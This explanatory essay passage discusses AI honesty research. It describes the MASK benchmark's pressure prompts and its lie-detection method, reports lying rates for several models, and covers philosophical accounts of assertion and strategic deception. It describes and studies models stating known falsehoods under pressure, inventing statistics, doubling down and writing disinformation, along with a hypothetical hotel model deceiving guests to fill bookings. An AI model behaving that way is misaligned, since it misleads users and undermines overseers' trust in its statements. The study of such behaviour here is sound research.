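The MASK benchmark applies part of this test on a large scale. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 1,500 examples, 500 of which they keep private. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. It includes a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. The prompts are of six kinds:

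- **Known facts:** the situation encourages the model to deny a well-documented fact.
- **Situation-provided facts:** the system prompt privately tells the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else.
- **Doubling down:** the model has already said something false and must now stand by it or take it back.
- **Fabricated statistics:** the model has a reason to invent or alter figures.
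- **Continuations:** a user asks it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood.
- **Disinformation:** a user asks it to write misinformation.

Scale Labs' *MASK* page explains how the researchers establish what a model believes and whether it lies:

1. They ask a direct question three times without any pressure, for example whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. If the answers differ, they conclude that the model has no belief.
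2. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions once each. If either answer conflicts with the first three, they again record no belief.
3. They give the model the pressure prompt. Another language model then reads all the responses and records which answer, if any, each one supports.
4. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, they count a lie. If the two match, they count the model as honest. Evasive responses and cases without a belief form a third group.

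*The MASK Benchmark* adopts a definition in which a liar also intends someone to accept the false statement. The researchers rely on realistic scenarios, such as writing a press statement, in which the model's words could plausibly mislead someone, and they don't check for this intention separately.

The consistency checks exclude most guesswork. A model that answered yes or no at random would give the same answer three times with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. If each related answer then had an even chance of agreeing, the model would pass every check with a probability of 1/16. Its statement under pressure would contradict its supposed belief half the time, so chance would produce lies in only

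1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32

of the examples, or about 3 percent.

### How often models lied

The rates the researchers found in 30 models were much higher. The table gives five of them as percentages. In the remaining cases from a single run, the model was evasive or had no belief.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Lied at least once in ten runs | Accuracy of its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
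| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 20.8 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Results from ten runs help separate lying from random variation. If GPT-4o had a 44.5 percent chance of lying on every example in every run, it would lie at least once in ten runs on 1 − 0.555¹⁰ ≈ 99.7 percent of examples. The actual figure was 63.0 percent, and on another 14.5 percent of examples it never lied and was usually honest. Whether it lied therefore depended heavily on the situation, as we would expect of a disposition.

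GPT-4o also tended to admit its lies. The researchers followed each response with a question meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned persona. Excluding evasive responses, its reports about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of cases. A model that confessed every time would have matched only about 67 percent, the share of these responses that were lies. This is good evidence that in many cases the pressure had changed only what the model said.

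Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (Spearman correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which supports attributing beliefs to them and fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single credence explains more of the behavior of stronger models.

However, it makes the honesty scores harder to compare, because a model can't lie on this measure unless it has a belief. Suppose a small model has a belief in 40 percent of the examples and lies in half of those, while a large one has a belief in 80 percent and lies in 40 percent of those. Their lying rates are

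0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32,

so the small model gets the better score although it lies more readily when it has something to lie about. Llama 3.2 1B's low rate of lying may have a similar explanation. When the researchers left out examples without a belief, the link between size and dishonesty weakened, and on the ten-run measure it disappeared. Their results show that greater size didn't make these models more honest, but are weak evidence that it made them less so.

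Some newer models do far better. On the private examples, Scale Labs lists honesty scores of up to about 96 percent, including 95.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning. The score is the share of responses that aren't lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count toward it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the open model gpt-oss-120b 88.3 percent, but most of the models it compares score around 45 percent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama 3.3 70B's activations raised its score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 percent. Changing a model's activations can therefore reduce its tendency to lie under pressure without teaching it new facts.

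A high score on MASK doesn't show that a model would be bad at deceiving people. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 scored high on MASK but did about average as an impostor in a social deduction game. There was no significant relation between the two measures, though a study of only 12 models could easily have missed one.

### Whether the neutral answer deserves priority

MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and its answer under pressure as a possible lie. We usually do the same with people. If stingy Joe tells his wife there is beer in the fridge and tells a guest there isn't, we assume he believes what he told his wife, because he had no reason to mislead her.

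But a neutral question doesn't guarantee a sincere answer. Suppose a company has trained a model to say that its phone chargers are safe. When someone asks neutrally, the model says so three times and answers two related questions consistently with that claim. An engineer then presses it to finish a warning label before noon, and it writes that the charger can overheat. It also recommends a recall and cancels an order for more chargers. Under MASK's scoring rule, the warning would count as a lie, although the model's actions fit the warning better than the neutral answers. MASK's own examples avoid this problem because the pressure in them always favors a falsehood, but the rule still depends on the neutral answers being sincere.

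The neutral prompt also provides context, since it describes the model as a helpful assistant. If the assistant is only one of a model's characters, the others may have different opinions. The best reason to give the assistant's answers priority would be that they agree with how the model reasons and acts in many settings. MASK's two related questions provide a little evidence of this, but they are also neutral questions. MASK has no belief questions for situation-provided facts, which make up 27 percent of the private examples. For these, the researchers assume that the model believes the information in its system prompt.

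MASK can't always distinguish a lie from a change of role, because it doesn't test what a model infers or does under pressure. Its designers tried to avoid this problem by excluding obvious fiction and prompts that offer new evidence. Berger and Dung report the criticism that some scenarios in deception research are still recognizable as fiction, including one from the MASK researchers in which a model plays a political campaigner phoning a voter. If a model lies only because the prompt seems to require role-play, it should stop once clearly asked to be honest.

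Berger and Dung also propose testing what the behavior responds to. A model that deceives for a purpose should respond strongly to changes in what it can gain, while a model playing a character should respond more to how the prompt describes the character. For the hotel's model, we could vary the number of empty rooms and, separately, whether the prompt describes the assistant as scrupulous or sly. If the model lied about the pool only when there were rooms to fill, regardless of the description, that would favor the lying reading. The test isn't decisive, because a model could also play a character who responds to incentives.

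### Whether models assert anything

Lying requires assertion, and some philosophers doubt that models assert anything. Reto Gubelmann argues that models cannot yet perform speech acts. According to Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Gubelmann holds that models lack intentions because they don't set their own goals. Setting one's own goals seems too demanding a condition on lying. A receptionist who knows his boss is in but tells callers she is out is lying, even if his only goal is the one she gave him.

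Another worry is whether a chatbot can take on the commitment that comes with assertion, which is to defend a claim or withdraw it if challenged. A chatbot can do both within a conversation, but it may remember nothing the next day, and it has no reputation of its own to lose. Its direct answers to questions therefore share many, but not all, of the features of assertion.

The case for assertion is weaker when a model writes on someone else's behalf. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a MASK example in which a model continued a user's draft claiming that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. The lie detector Jev classified the continuation as an assertion, but the reference judge found that the model had committed itself to nothing. Of the detector's 13 false alarms on such drafts, 11 were of this kind. A ghostwriter who adds false sentences to a client's speech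 may share the blame for deceiving the audience, but it isn't obvious that she lies to them. Continuations and requests for disinformation make up a third of MASK's private examples, so the overall scores mix fairly clear lies with more doubtful ones.

### What models make of Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it. If she is only reading the sentence aloud, she doesn't present herself as believing any of it, so there is no conflict.

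In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand this connection between assertion and belief. They gave 12 models sentences about 200 everyday propositions, all spoken by a woman called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. The models generally accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less often than an ordinary sentence and more often than an outright contradiction, as people do. Rewording the sentence made little difference. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 40 percentage points when the models answered without reasoning and 53 when they reasoned. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 15 and 6 points. The models were therefore sensitive to whether Robin was asserting the claim, and not just to her wording.

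The researchers then investigated how the models reached these judgments. They described 12 situations Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. They also gave it the sentences and had it rate how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should combine the two as follows:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

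If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out.

Most models didn't do this consistently. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but believes it is false. For example, she has read a glass skywalk's safety inspection but still thinks the floor will give way. Most models predicted that she would assert what she believed, that the skywalk isn't safe, and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet many of the same models accepted this situation as a possible explanation when they were given the sentence they had predicted she would not say. With reasoning switched on, the models in each family accepted between 27 and 58 percent of the situations they should have ruled out.

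The models' written reasoning often applied a known rule about Moore-paradoxical sentences. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and they tested only one form of the paradox, in English.

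The study doesn't settle whether models assert, because the models were judging Robin's words rather than speaking for themselves. A person can also follow a rule of conversation without being able to work out why it holds. A dispositionalist would learn more from seeing whether a model avoids telling people things that conflict with how it reasons and acts. MASK provides some evidence about this, and many models did badly. But people who lie are still asserting, so a low honesty score is no reason to deny that models assert.

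### Deception without full belief

Some philosophers avoid these questions by defining deception in a way that doesn't require assertion or full belief. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) sets the minimal condition that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. He uses "goal" in a thin sense, for whatever goals we can attribute to a system to help explain and predict its behavior. He then compares the systems that meet this condition along five dimensions: how skillfully they deceive, how well they learn to deceive, how inclined they are to deceive, how explicitly they represent what they are doing, and how much they know about their situation.

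His account applies to the hotel's model even if the model is in between believing and not believing that the pool will be closed. It applies as long as the model outputs "open" because guests who believe this make more bookings. The account is therefore useful for protecting guests, since guests can be misled whatever the model believes.

But the condition also covers some honest mistakes. In Thormann's example, a model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user doubts this, the model links to one of the forums and convinces her. If the model's goal is to satisfy users, and convincing her helps, it meets Dung's condition even though it has only passed on its own error. Dung agrees that what a system believes matters more in systems that have beliefs, and he doesn't offer the minimal condition as a full definition of deception.

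Thormann's own definition keeps a role for belief but asks for less of it. A "g-belief" (short for generalized belief) is a state whose function is to guide behavior together with a "g-desire", so that the behavior tends to bring about what the system g-desires if the g-belief is true. The two must also combine flexibly, with different pairs leading to different behavior. Even a thermostat has g-beliefs about the temperature. A system strategically deceives someone about p if it

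- causes her to believe p, which is false, or keeps her from learning the truth,
- g-believes that p is false, and
- acts as it does because it g-desires that she believe p and g-believes that its behavior will make her believe it.

A thermostat can't do this, because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone else believes. The seahorse model doesn't do it either, since it g-believes what it says. Thormann's definition also excludes accidental falsehoods and fixed reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead whenever a predator comes near.

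Thormann's definition is, however, much harder to apply. Researchers have found activation patterns that track truth, and others that appear when a prompt tells a model to lie. In one study he cites, replacing some of the patterns for lying with those for honesty made models answer honestly. But Thormann says it remains unclear whether these states work together as his definition requires, and whether models represent how their own words affect a listener's beliefs. He proposes training a probe to detect such a representation, then disrupting the representation to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

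G-beliefs also don't have to be very coherent. The hotel's model might represent the pool as closed when it schedules lifeguards and as open when it orders towels. Thormann's definition could count it as g-believing that the pool is closed, and so as deceiving the guest, even though it has no settled belief that its answer contradicts. Neither account defines lying, since someone can deceive without lying, as Athanasius did, or tell a lie that nobody believes and so deceive no one.

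A simpler experiment would help to show whether the hotel's model was deceiving the guest in Thormann's sense. Suppose the guest mentions that she has seen the notice about the repairs. A model that only had a habit of calling the pool open would probably repeat that it was open. A model that was trying to make her believe the pool was open would need a new approach, such as telling her that the notice was out of date.
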